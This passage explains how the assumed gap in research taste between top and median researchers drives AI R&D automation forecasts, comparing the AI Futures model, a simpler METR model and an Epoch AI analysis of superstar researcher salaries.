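The 3.7 figure comes from a survey of only 12 people. Their answers fit a constant multiplier per SD within the human range, but they can't show whether the rule holds at nine SDs, which no human reaches. Interviews for an earlier forecast suggested that a laboratory staffed only by top researchers would progress about 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only by median researchers. The superintelligent researcher is about 14 times as good as the best human if k is 3.7, and about 39 times as good if k is 6.25.

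The assumed gap also affects whether progress accelerates. If computing power and coding ability stay fixed, a simplified version of the model is:

growth rate of software ∝ taste ÷ S^β

Here S is the efficiency of software and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If better software improves taste in proportion to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates when m is larger than β. The value of m is proportional to the logarithm of the human gap. If top researchers had only 2 times the median taste and everything else stayed the same, m would fall by almost half:

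log 2 ÷ log 3.7 ≈ 0.53

This makes the AI Futures model much more sensitive to human differences than Davidson and Houlden's list of gains is. With one developer's settings, the model gave a 38 percent chance that better taste alone would make progress accelerate, and a smaller human gap would lower that chance. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids this sensitivity by not treating taste as a separate skill. As a result, it can't forecast how fast progress would be after AI overtakes the best researchers, and METR notes that progress could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.

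Even a well-measured gap in research taste would be a gap in competence, which may not reflect a difference in learning ability. Researchers develop taste by running experiments and learning from books and colleagues, and some of it goes out of date as their field changes. A top researcher may learn from each experience at the same speed as a median one but have had twice as many useful experiences.

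Salaries could greatly overstate differences in research ability, as Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains. The best-paid AI researchers earn over 100 times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. However, a laboratory has enough computing power for only a few large experiments. Suppose it can run ten, from which a very good researcher would get two useful results and a star would get three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all find the same two. A third result could improve a product with nearly a billion users, so the company may pay far more for someone who is only 1.5 times as good.
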